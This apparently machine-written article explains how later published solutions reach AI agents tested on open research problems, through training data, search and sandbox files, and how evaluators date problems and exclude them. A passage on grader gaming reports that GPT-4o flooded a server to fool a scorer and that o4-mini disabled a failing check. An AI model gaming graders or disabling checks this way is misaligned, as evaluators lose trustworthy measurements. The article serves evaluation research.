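# Keeping later solutions out of capability evaluations for agents on open research problems

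## Open problems as tests, and how later solutions reach an agent

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results, and uses the scores to compare systems or to predict how a system would perform outside the test. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps. At each step, the agent calls a tool (such as a command line, a code editor or a web search), reads the result and chooses what to do next. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives debugging software and finding security flaws as typical tasks. Evaluators also give agents open research problems, because this is the most direct way to test whether an agent can solve a problem that specialists have tried and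 failed to solve.

The answers to ordinary exam questions can end up in a model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, test models on open problems because the literature holds no complete solution for a model to reproduce. They also give a reason they consider more basic, which is that solving such a problem shows directly that AI can advance a field. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, had made a similar case with 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites. Such questions are often hard, and the people who posted them wanted the answers.

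Answers to open problems are hard to mark. Nie and colleagues had no reference answers, so they used language models to screen candidate answers before human experts reviewed them, and they concede that the screens are often wrong. Their best model got 15% of the questions past the screen, but passing does not mean an answer is correct. Most open questions can be marked dependably only after someone publishes a solution and other specialists accept it. An evaluator who uses the problem from that point on is running a retrospective evaluation, a test on a solved problem in which the agent is placed at a date before the solution. The score is meaningful only if the agent has no access to anything from after that date.

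There are exceptions, mostly in mathematics. For some problems, the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group. No known technique produces one, but a short program can test any candidate. For other problems, the solution can be written as a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) asked models to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures about integer sequences this way. The best model on the full set resolved 30% of them at up to \$50 per attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 harder conjectures from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and the other four models resolved none.

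Both methods limit which problems can be used. Most open problems call for a general proof and offer no object to check, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its own problems have no solution of the required form. With Lean, a model can find a correct argument and still fail because it cannot formalise it. These tests also become less useful as their problems are solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the organisation retires each problem once anyone solves it, so it reports no percentage scores for individual systems. For his conjectures, Adamczewski instead suggests dropping those resolved before each new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. A test that starts with open problems therefore becomes retrospective as they are solved, and later solutions could again reach the agent.

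### Three routes

A later solution is any solution, partial solution or record-setting improvement that became public after the date the test sets for the agent. It can reach the agent through training data, search or the test environment.

A model can absorb a later solution from its training data before the test begins, and then reproduce it, or its decisive step, without any tool. An agent can also find the solution by searching during the test, in a source such as a preprint, a forum thread or a code repository. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that do web research, calls the first route internal leakage and the second external leakage.

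An agent can get the answer from its test environment even if it doesn't remember the answer and has no internet access. Evaluators commonly run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach, but the sandbox itself may contain the answer. In CAISI's own tests of hacking skill, agents were meant to obtain a secret string by breaking into a system, but they discovered it in a configuration file they could open. Material that comes with the agent can also contain answers. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that some agents for machine-learning competitions carry a library of advice drawn from public competition write-ups, and that the libraries' developers typically do not report whether they left out the competitions under test.

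CAISI treats training data separately from the other two routes and uses "solution contamination" only for solutions an agent finds during the test. This distinction is useful in practice because an evaluator can change the search tool or clean the files, but usually can't remove a solution from a trained model. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) puts all three routes on one checklist. That suits transcript review, because a reviewer reading a transcript (the full log of an agent's messages, commands and tool results) may see a suspiciously ready answer before knowing where it came from.

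An agent that copies a later solution submits a good answer that somebody else worked out. Grader gaming is a different fault, in which the agent has no solution and exploits a weakness in the scoring program. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. In another, o4-mini was supposed to repair code that failed a built-in check, but it disabled the check.

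Defences against one fault therefore do little against the other. Adamczewski and Bloom pass each submission through a proof checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. The checker would reject a fake proof but accept a published proof copied line by line. Both faults have the same effect on the measurement, and in judging that effect NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, sets aside whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. An agent that looks up a paper when nobody told it not to may have behaved reasonably, but its score still fails to measure what the evaluator intended.

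### The dating rule

Each route has a date attached. Let *s* be the solution date, the earliest date on which, so far as anyone knows, a solution to the problem was public. Let *c* be the training cutoff, the date after which nothing should have entered the model's training data. Let *r* be the retrieval cutoff, the date after which nothing may appear in what the agent's search tools return, and *b* the date of the newest file in the test environment. By the dating rule a test is clean only if

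*c* < *s*, *r* < *s* and *b* < *s*,

or, more briefly, max(*c*, *r*, *b*) < *s*. Where the agent has no search tool, *r* drops out. Where it searches today's web, *r* is the day of the test, and every problem with a published solution fails.

In an invented example, a conjecture about graph colouring has been open since 2011, and a mathematician posts the first known proof on 12 March 2026, so *s* is that day. An evaluator prepares one set of files and one dated search tool, and tests two models from different developers.

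| Test | *c* | *r* | *b* | Latest of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dated search | 30 Sep 2025 | 28 Feb 2026 | 15 Jan 2026 | 28 Feb 2026 | passes |
| Model B, dated search | 30 Jun 2026 | 28 Feb 2026 | 15 Jan 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | fails |
| Model A, web of 1 Oct 2026 | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | fails |

With the same files and search tool, the same problem is a fair test of Model A but not of the newer Model B, whose training data runs more than three months past the proof. Taking the search tool away from Model B would not make the test fair. The test would also become unfair for Model A if the evaluator gave it access to the current web.

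Passing is necessary but not sufficient. The date *s* reflects only the solutions people have noticed. If a reader later finds the proof in a doctoral thesis from 2019, *s* moves back seven years and Model A's pass becomes a failure, although nothing about the test has changed. The other dates can also be wrong, since a developer may misstate a training cutoff and a web page can keep its old date after somebody edits it. The condition on *b* raises a different problem, because evaluators often write up a problem for testing after its solution has appeared. Such a file breaks the rule even if it contains no hints, and someone then has to read it to check, because its date can no longer rule them out.

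It also matters who found the solution. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems with solutions that appeared in 2026. For 55 of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. They argue that a model cannot count as rediscovering a solution produced by its own developer's system, whatever the dates. This seems right, if only because a developer may hold its system's output for some time before anyone publishes it. If Model A's developer had produced the March proof, Model A would pass the date check, but the evaluator should still set the result aside.

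### Finding, rediscovering, solving

Yao and colleagues gave agents the same problems under three conditions common in work on this subject. In a closed-book test, the agent has no search or web access. With frozen retrieval, it can search only documents as they stood before the retrieval cutoff. On the live web, it can search and open today's pages. The choice of condition matters because a correct answer can support the claim that the agent can find a known solution, rediscover one, or solve a problem nobody has solved. Rediscovery means solving a problem that others have already solved, without access to the published solution.

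In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems that a public website listed as open, and got 13 correct answers to the questions as intended. In five cases the agent had pointed to a solution already in print. In three it had worked out an answer, and human checkers then found an independent solution in the literature. The team could find no earlier solution for the remaining five, three of which answered only part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions the agent looked up and the 700 were selected using the website's labels.

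The three answers in the middle group show how hard it is to establish rediscovery after the fact. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning logs to check that it had not taken the solutions directly from the literature, but they accept that the model may have absorbed them in training. The dating rule doesn't help, because one of the published answers dates from 1981 and another is close to a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, so *s* is far earlier than the training cutoff of any current model. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum from reproducing a solution outright to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research. They admit that it can be hard to place a given proof on this spectrum.

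A claim to have solved an open problem depends on a literature search that finds no earlier solution, and such a search is never conclusive. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents its problem as the first in the Erdős collection that the community recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution found. A volunteer with a good record of finding forgotten proofs had looked for one without success, but the paper acknowledges that one may still exist. When a problem really is open, web access can't leak a solution to the agent, and Epoch AI gives the systems it tests a search tool.

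Finding published solutions is a useful skill. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used the model to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that were not marked as solved. The result became the subject of a public dispute that year. They note that mathematicians had wasted considerable effort on problems that were already solved. Scientific American reports that AI tools have since helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through a kind of literature search.

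Instead of keeping agents from published work, *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an agent for machine-learning competitions, raises the possibility of treating all existing solutions as "fair game" and asking agents to improve on them. This seems sound as a way to use agents, but it doesn't help an evaluator predict what an agent will do where no solution exists. The paper also acknowledges that its agent's gains from longer search might partly come from having more chances to recall a known solution.

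Reporting one of these abilities as another is an error, and it can be a large one. In Yao and colleagues' tests, no agent solved more than 7 of 40 recently solved problems closed-book, while the best agent solved 27 with access to the live web.

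## How far access to published solutions raises scores on recently solved mathematics

The 7 and 27 solved problems come from the main experiment in *OpenFrontiers*, in which Yao and colleagues tested seven agents. The problems, agents and grading were the same under all three access conditions, so the differences between the scores measure the effect of access.

### The problems and how they are stated

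The benchmark has 200 mathematical problems, 110 of them solved in 2026 and 90 still open. To find the solved ones, Yao and colleagues compared successive versions of published problem lists and searched 2026 preprints and public releases of AI-produced solutions. They admitted a problem only if it had been a public research question before it was solved, the solution settled exactly the question posed, and they could find no earlier solution. A second reviewer then tried to overturn each new entry.

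For every solved problem, they recorded the earliest public solution they could find, such as the first version of a preprint, a dated forum post, a change to a code repository or a new edition of a problem list. They read version histories and forum threads, but concede that their search was not exhaustive. When they re-checked an earlier version of the benchmark, they had to drop one group-theory problem because its answer was already in the literature, and another because its supposed solution was wrong.

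The benchmark states each problem in Lean. Lean's compiler tracks what remains to be shown after each step of a proof, and the command "sorry" closes any remaining goal without proving it (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A problem can therefore be a file containing a precise theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and a solution is the same file with a real proof instead. For yes/no questions, the agent also has to fill in the answer, but Yao and colleagues give no credit for the answer alone, since a guess would be right half the time.

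A file that states a problem can also give away its solution. The team took 93 of the 200 statements word for word from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of problems written in Lean, and adapted another 47. The collection's files are updated as problems are solved, and at least 35 of them recorded the answer to a problem in the solved set, so the team kept these files out of the test environment. It also rewrote the comments in 47 of its own files, turning titles that asserted a result into questions and removing sentences that hinted at the method of solution. Wikipedia links now lead to a revision from before the solution, and each problem has a neutral number in a scrambled order.

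These files are newer than the solutions, which violates the dating rule's condition on *b*. AI agents did most of the checking. Two of them reviewed each statement, one comparing it with the original source and the other looking for a loophole that would make it easy to prove or refute. They passed 139 statements outright and found only minor problems in the other 61. Lean's standard automatic proof methods could neither prove nor refute any of the 200. That rules out the crudest mistakes, but both reviewers could still have failed to notice that a statement was slightly easier than the original question, particularly if AI reviewers tend to miss the same things.

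The agents worked on 50 of the 200 problems, 40 solved and 10 open. A script chose them, favoring important problems whose solutions the team had verified itself, either by compiling a full Lean proof or by recomputing a finite object that settles the question. The script required an importance score of at least 4 out of 5, but accepted a 3 for problems that humans had solved after 30 June 2026. Three problems entered through this exception, and they had a large effect on the results.

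### Access, isolation and grading

Each attempt ran in a fresh sandbox containing the problem's Lean files, Lean's mathematics library and Python with three mathematical packages. Commands in the sandbox had no network connection and could not access the answers or grading files. The agent's control software was similarly isolated and could reach its model only through a gateway. In the closed-book and frozen conditions, the gateway removed the web tools that model developers run on their own servers, because a model could otherwise have used them to search the web even though the sandbox was offline.

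With frozen retrieval, the agent could search the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia, the publication catalogue OpenAlex, and MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. The tool blocked all other sites and returned only content that was public before 6 January 2026. It supplied the last version of each preprint and Wikipedia article from before that date. It showed only journal and proceedings records from OpenAlex, because the catalogue's merged preprint records can include an abstract from after the cutoff.

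The tool can leak later results even if it shows only old versions of pages, because the search engines behind it index today's text. Suppose a Wikipedia article now reports that a certain graph refutes a conjecture. An agent that suspects this graph could search for its name and get the article as a hit. The hit would confirm the guess even if the tool then displayed an old revision that never mentions the graph. Yao and colleagues therefore rechecked every hit against the historical text the agent would see, a protection that a search engine's own date filter does not offer.

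The paper uses one retrieval cutoff for all the problems and describes it as a week before the earliest evidence of a solution, although an appendix starts the range of solution dates at 5 January. For most of the 40 problems the gap is much longer, since 32 of the solutions appeared after June. The early cutoff makes leakage unlikely, but it also withholds months of legitimate partial progress that the people who solved these problems could have read.

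In the live-web condition, the test software logged every address the agent opened. Yao and colleagues treat this condition as a measure of leakage and the closed-book condition as their main test.

Two independent programs graded each proof. The first compiled the submission, checked that it proved exactly the assigned theorem and used only Lean's standard axioms, and replayed it in the kernel, the small core of Lean that determines whether a proof is valid. The second was Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, which rechecks the whole proof without loading any files the submission may have written. A problem counted as solved only if both programs accepted the proof. The team had to correct Comparator while adapting it to their version of Lean, because one of the attacks in Comparator's test suite would otherwise have succeeded.

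### What the agents solved

The seven agents used two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and four open-weight models. Each agent had one attempt of up to three hours at each problem in each condition. Under the native protocol, the attempt ended when the agent stopped. Under the continuation protocol, the test software resumed the session and displayed the remaining time until a submission passed a preliminary check, the time ran out, or the agent stalled. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 40.

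| Agent | Native, closed-book | Native, frozen | Native, live web | Continued, closed-book | Continued, frozen | Continued, live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
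| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Seven agents each ran under two protocols, for a total of 14 runs and 560 attempts at solved problems in each condition. They succeeded 28 times closed-book (5%), 25 times with frozen retrieval (4%) and 181 times on the live web (32%).

In 167 of the 181 live-web successes, the agent had fetched a known source of the solution, such as a preprint, a repository or the problem's own web page. Yao and colleagues identified these cases by matching logged web addresses against the solution sources they had found for each problem. The count may be too low, because an agent could have read the solution on a page that was not on their list. Some of the 167 attempts may also not have needed the source, because an agent may have looked up the answer to an easy problem it could have solved alone.

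Access to the live web didn't always lead to a solved problem. Qwen3.8-27B gained only one or two problems from it, and even the best run left 13 of the 40 unsolved. An agent has to find the solution and then produce a Lean file that compiles against the statement it was given. But a complete Lean proof was already public for 34 of the 40 problems, so the live web often supplied the formalisation as well as the mathematical idea. Agents without web access might score higher on a test that accepts ordinary written proofs, which could narrow the gap between runs with and without access.

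All 53 successes without live web access came on eight problems, and 44 of them came on the three that entered the set with the lower importance score. Humans had solved all three with short constructions. Across the two conditions, the agents succeeded in about half of their 84 attempts at these three problems. They made 1,036 attempts at the other 37 and succeeded in nine, less than 1%. Of the 21 problems with the top importance score, they solved only Stallings' equalizer conjecture about free groups, which a single finite object settles, and they solved it once. The 5% average therefore describes hardly any of the problems. If the benchmark had included six such easy problems instead of three, the closed-book scores could have roughly doubled without any change in the agents.

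Some agents also gave up very early. In the native closed-book test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped after a median of 0.3 minutes and left a Lean file in only 3 of 50 attempts. Continuation raised its score from 0 to 4, but 41 of the 50 continued attempts stalled, and the median attempt still lasted only about five minutes. On the live web, the median was 36 minutes. Effort therefore explains part of the difference between conditions for this agent, but it can't explain most of the gap in general. GPT-6.1-sol's median continued closed-book attempt lasted the full three hours, and the agent still solved 20 more problems on the live web.

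With one attempt per problem, chance also affects scores. GLM-5.3 solved two problems closed-book under the native protocol and none under continuation, although continuation gives an agent at least as much time. A difference of one or two problems between runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The rise in scores with live web access is much larger and appears in all 14 runs.

The ten open problems served as a partial control. No agent produced an accepted proof of any of them closed-book or with frozen retrieval. In three live-web runs, both checkers accepted a proof of one problem labeled open before any review. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without a published solution, so most likely someone had recently solved this one and the label was out of date.

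### Choosing the right baseline

Yao and colleagues estimate how retrievable the answers are from the difference between live-web and closed-book scores. However, live-web access gives the agent both the later solution and the older literature, including definitions, known lemmas and methods from neighbouring problems. Using this older material is ordinary research and doesn't indicate contamination. Comparing the live web with frozen retrieval comes closer to isolating the effect of later material, because the agent can search in both conditions.

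If *A*, *B* and *C* are an agent's scores closed-book, with frozen retrieval and on the live web, the total gain splits into two parts:

*C* − *A* = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*).

The total gain is the sum of two parts. The first is what the older literature adds, and the second is mostly what later material adds. For GPT-6.1-sol under continuation, the total gain is 20 problems, with −2 from the first part and 22 from the second. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it is also 20, with −1 from the first part and 21 from the second.

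In this experiment the older literature made almost no difference, so both comparisons lead to the same conclusion. Frozen retrieval scored above closed-book in two of the 14 runs and below it in four (the paper's text gives three, but its results table shows four). An evaluator couldn't have known beforehand that the older literature would matter so little. In a field where the work is largely combining published findings, *B* − *A* could be large, and a comparison with closed-book would then count legitimate use of the literature as leakage.

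The second part, *C* − *B*, also includes other effects, so it likely overstates the effect of later solutions somewhat. On the live web, agents can open older material on sites that the frozen tool refused, such as lecture notes and code repositories, and the search may work better. In the logs, 92% of the live-web successes followed a visit to a known solution source, which suggests that the overstatement is small here.

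### Erdős Problem 152

Problem 152, which concerns Sidon sets, shows in detail how a later solution reaches an agent. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 3} is not one because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, as *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) notes. The set {1, 2, 5} is one, with sums 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10. Only 10 is isolated, meaning that neither of its neighbours, 9 and 11, is a sum. Let *f*(*n*) be the smallest number of isolated sums that a Sidon set of *n* numbers can have. The problem is to determine whether *f*(*n*) grows without limit as *n* grows.

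Tsoukalas and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google DeepMind, ran a proof-writing agent on 353 Erdős problems stated in Lean and solved nine, including one they date to 1994. Their paper appeared in late May 2026, but Yao and colleagues found that a Lean proof of that problem had been public since 3 April. An evaluator who took the solution date *s* from the paper would have set it about seven weeks too late.

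All 28 closed-book and frozen-retrieval attempts at Problem 152 failed. On the live web, the agents solved it in 11 of 14 runs, each time after opening the problem's web page or its forum thread, which links to the proof. Other pages reveal less but still enough to help. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152*, in Formal Conjectures, gives the answer as "True" and notes that the company's agent has proved it, along with a stronger version in which *f*(*n*) grows at least in proportion to *n*². An agent that read only this entry would know to try proving the statement rather than disproving it, and would know that a formal proof exists.

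Without live web access, none of the seven models solved the problem, even though the proof was public more than two months before the earliest cutoff date that the team applied to any of them. The dating rule therefore classes the closed-book test on this problem as unclean for all seven. A solution that was public before a training cutoff may never have entered the training data, or the model may be unable to reproduce it. Excluding problems by date is a precaution that will sometimes remove problems a model hasn't learned.

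The 28 failures also don't show that the problem is out of reach for current models. After their main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a much simpler agent, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro revised its proof in response to error messages from Lean. Given 100 independent attempts per problem, it solved all nine, including Problem 152, which The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* counts among the harder ones. A single three-hour attempt could easily fail on a problem that a model would solve at least once in 100 attempts.

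### Lineage exclusion and the clean subset

Problem 152 is one of the 55 problems whose solution materials credit an AI system. OpenAI's models are credited on 46, Anthropic's on 5, Google's on 4 and Harmonic's on 3; some solutions credit more than one company's models. Of the 55 solutions, 41 appeared after June 2026. A model with a training cutoff of 30 June 2026 would pass the date check on all 41, even where its own developer had produced the solution.

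Yao and colleagues therefore apply lineage exclusion, which drops a problem for any model from the developer whose system solved it. This can discard a fair problem, since the earlier system's proof may never have entered the later model's training data, but outsiders usually can't check whether it did. Another 36 solutions disclose AI assistance but credit the result to humans. The rule doesn't exclude these problems, even if the developer of the model under test has records of the conversations. It also wouldn't drop a problem for a model trained on the outputs of another developer's system, even if that system had solved the problem.

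The clean subset combines lineage exclusion with the date check, and it shrinks quickly. Of the 40 solved problems, OpenAI's systems solved 21. The selection script had set this as a maximum, so that 19 would remain for OpenAI's models. Eight of the 40 have solutions dated on or before 30 June, and four of these eight are among the 21 already removed. The count for an OpenAI model with that cutoff is therefore

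40 − 21 − 4 = 15.

Anthropic's systems solved only two of the 40 problems, both after June, which leaves 40 − 2 − 8 = 30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The team knew of no published training cutoffs for the open-weight models, so it used their release dates, which is the cautious choice (a stated cutoff can be wrong). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September 2026, after most of the solutions, so five problems remain for it. The scores below are from the continuation protocol.

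| Agent | Cutoff applied | Clean problems | Closed-book | Frozen | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 30 June 2026 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 June 2026 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13 June 2026 | 33 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One might expect a score to fall once the suspect problems are gone. GPT-6.1-sol's closed-book score rises, from 7 of 40 (17.5%) to 4 of 15 (26.7%). The other 25 problems account for the difference. The agent solved 7 − 4 = 3 of them, or 12%, and the full score is the weighted average of the two groups:

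7/40 = (15/40) × (4/15) + (25/40) × (3/25).

The removed problems are probably harder for the agent than those that remain, which would explain the clean subset's higher success rate. OpenAI's systems solved most of the removed problems, including the long-standing question of whether every group is sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations can approximate it. The script included the three easy problems only if humans had solved them after June, so all three stay in the clean subset. They make up 7.5% of the full set but 20% of the 15 clean problems. If GPT-6.1-sol solved all three, it solved only one of the other 12 clean problems (8%), compared with 12% of the removed ones.

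The higher clean score therefore isn't evidence that the removed problems were free of contamination. An agent could have reproduced some of their solutions from memory and still scored lower on that group because the rest were so hard. The clean score is also very uncertain. If the 15 problems were a random sample, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 8% to 55%.

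Clean scores are just as hard to compare between models. GPT-6.1-sol's 4 of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 3 of 30 come from different sets of problems. The counts imply that only 13 problems are clean for both models, so a fair ranking would have to use those 13.

The subset is more useful for comparing one agent across conditions, because the problems stay the same. On its clean problems, GPT-6.1-sol scores 3 of 15 with frozen retrieval and 12 of 15 on the live web, a gain of 60 percentage points, compared with 55 on the full set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 50 points on its clean problems and 52.5 on the full set, and Kimi-K3 gains about 33 on both. For these three agents, published solutions raise the score about as much on problems the models should not have seen as on the full set.

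Each newer model will have fewer clean problems left, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new solutions. At present it has one, as 17 of the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom listed as open in August 2026 have since been solved. But if the leading developers' own systems find most of the new solutions, lineage exclusion will remove many of them from tests of those developers' models, which evaluators most want to test.

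## Solutions learned in training

A language model learns by predicting text. At each position in a training document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token becomes more likely. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, write the usual measure of error as

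*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | preceding text),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *y*ₜ is the correct token at position *t*. If the document is a proof, reducing *L* means making the tokens of each step more likely, given the steps before it. A single copy of a proof may leave little trace. But if many sites copy, summarise and discuss it, the model meets it again and again, and may end up able to reproduce it. It may also retain only a useful part, such as the fact that a conjecture is false or the idea behind the counterexample.

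Blocking web access doesn't remove solutions a model learned in training, because its weights are the same with or without the web. The main remedy is therefore to choose problems that nobody had solved by the training data cutoff.

### Problems solved after the training cutoff

The evaluator wants the training cutoff *c* to be earlier than the solution date *s*. If both dates are right, the model can't have learned a published solution in training, but either date can be wrong.

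Developers often state a cutoff only as a month, and researchers report different months for the same model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, list January 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, the month DeepSeek first released it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, thought R1's knowledge might end before August 2024. Li and colleagues also give two cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. A problem solved in early January 2025 would be a fair test of that model only if the December date is right.

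A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and often reward it for correct answers to set problems. Any of this material can be newer than the pretraining data. He and colleagues count a text as seen if it appeared at either of the two stages they use:

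*t* = max(*t*_pretraining, *t*_tuning),

where each *t* is 1 if the text was in that stage's data and 0 if it wasn't. They show that a test is free of leakage only if belonging to the test set makes a text no more or less likely to have been in the training data, and they guarantee this by checking each stage separately. The *c* in the dating rule should likewise be the latest date across all stages. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text up to September 2024, then tunes it on conversations that discuss a proof from February 2025. The model's real cutoff is then at least February 2025, even if the developer's documentation gives September 2024.

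The solution date is also hard to establish. A journal or conference may publish a result months after its first preprint, and the first public version may not be a paper, as with Erdős Problem 152. Talks are even harder to date, because a recording or a listener's notes can enter the training data without anyone recognising them as the solution.

Even with perfect dates, the supply of usable problems shrinks. A comparison of several models needs problems with *s* > max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ), so the latest cutoff sets the limit. Li and colleagues used models with cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, so they had to leave out every question resolved between those dates, because some of the models could have seen the answer and others couldn't. They point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, and so the fewest usable questions. Lineage exclusion removes more problems.

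When no reliable cutoff exists, an evaluator can use the model's release date instead. A developer can't have trained the released weights, at any stage, on text that appeared later, so the release date is a safe upper bound on *c*. Outsiders can also check it. For an open-weight model, anyone can compare the current files with the original ones. For a model hosted by the developer, the evaluator needs the date of the exact version tested, because the developer may replace the model without changing its name. The bound applies only to published material, so an evaluator still needs lineage exclusion.

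Using only problems solved after the model's release is safer, but the evaluator then discards every problem solved between the end of the training data and the release, including many that would have been fair to use. This is why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had so few clean problems in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) applies the date check to machine-learning research. The team started with 1,387 papers that had won awards or prominent slots at four 2025 conferences. GPT-5 extracted details such as computing needs and available code, and filters on these details cut the list to 90. The team then chose five by hand. They kept each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and older baseline methods, but removed its new method from the code. The agent has to invent its own method and beat the strongest baseline. To check each task,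 the team put the removed method back and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the published scores.

The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, and each task has one primary sub-task that determines its main score. The main agent used GPT-5 and made three runs per task, with up to 12 hours and \$10 of model use per run. The table lists the tasks by the date of the paper's first preprint and gives the gap between that date and 30 September 2024, the cutoff OpenAI states for GPT-5. The last column gives the agent's best score divided by the published method's score.

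| Task | First preprint | Days after stated cutoff | Best score relative to published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | 21 Oct 2024 | 21 | 0.96 |
| Replaying experience in reinforcement learning | 23 Oct 2024 | 23 | 0.34 |
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 22 Jan 2025 | 114 | 0.94 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 5 Jun 2025 | 248 | 1.07 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 9 Jun 2025 | 252 | 0.49 |

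Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Even on tasks where the agent reached ratios such as 0.96 and 0.94, the supplied baselines scored higher. The results did not improve when the team gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and \$10.

The one success came on the time-series task, where Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agent surpassed the published method. The task uses two versions of one metric. The agent scored 27% above the published method on one and 13% below it on the other, where it also fell below the baseline. The 1.07 in the table is the average of the two ratios. The result is more modest than that claim suggests, but it doesn't look like recall, because the paper appeared eight months after GPT-5's stated cutoff and the agent's method differed from the one the team had withheld.

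The dates don't justify concluding, as Garikaparthi and colleagues do, that their selection ensures the models had not seen the papers in training. Two of the preprints appeared only about three weeks after the cutoff, so the models could have seen them if OpenAI's date is slightly wrong or if later training included slightly newer material. ICLR, which accepted three of the five papers, posts submissions publicly during review, so the paper on learning new classes was probably readable some time before its preprint date. The team also relied on GPT-5's cutoff for the whole benchmark, although it tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex too, which came out later.

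None of the five tasks would pass the stricter release-date rule, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months after the last preprint. An evaluator applying that rule to GPT-5 would have had to wait for the following year's conferences.

The search tool and task materials add to the exposure. The main text gives the search tool's cutoff as October 2024, but an appendix gives 31 December. If the appendix is right, the two October preprints fall inside the permitted period, and only the team's list of 160 blocked web addresses kept the agent from them. The task description for learning new classes also suggests using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The published method is a technique of this kind, so the suggestion narrows the methods the agent is likely to try.

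The low scores are weak evidence that the models didn't know the solutions. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a short description of each withheld method's central idea. With this hint, its average relative score rose from 0.39 to 0.53, but it didn't beat the baseline on any task. In one case, the agent understood the idea and planned it correctly, but its program never generated the data the method depends on. A model that had learned only a paper's central idea in training could have failed in the same way.

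The agent's proposals are better evidence of whether it had learned the solution in training. In more than 20 runs on learning new classes, it kept combining LoRA with penalties for changing important weights. The published method instead separates the size of each weight update from its direction and freezes the earlier directions. If GPT-5 had learned this method, at least some runs would probably have tried it. Recall is therefore unlikely for this task, but these runs don't show whether it occurred in the other four.

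### When each record answers the one before

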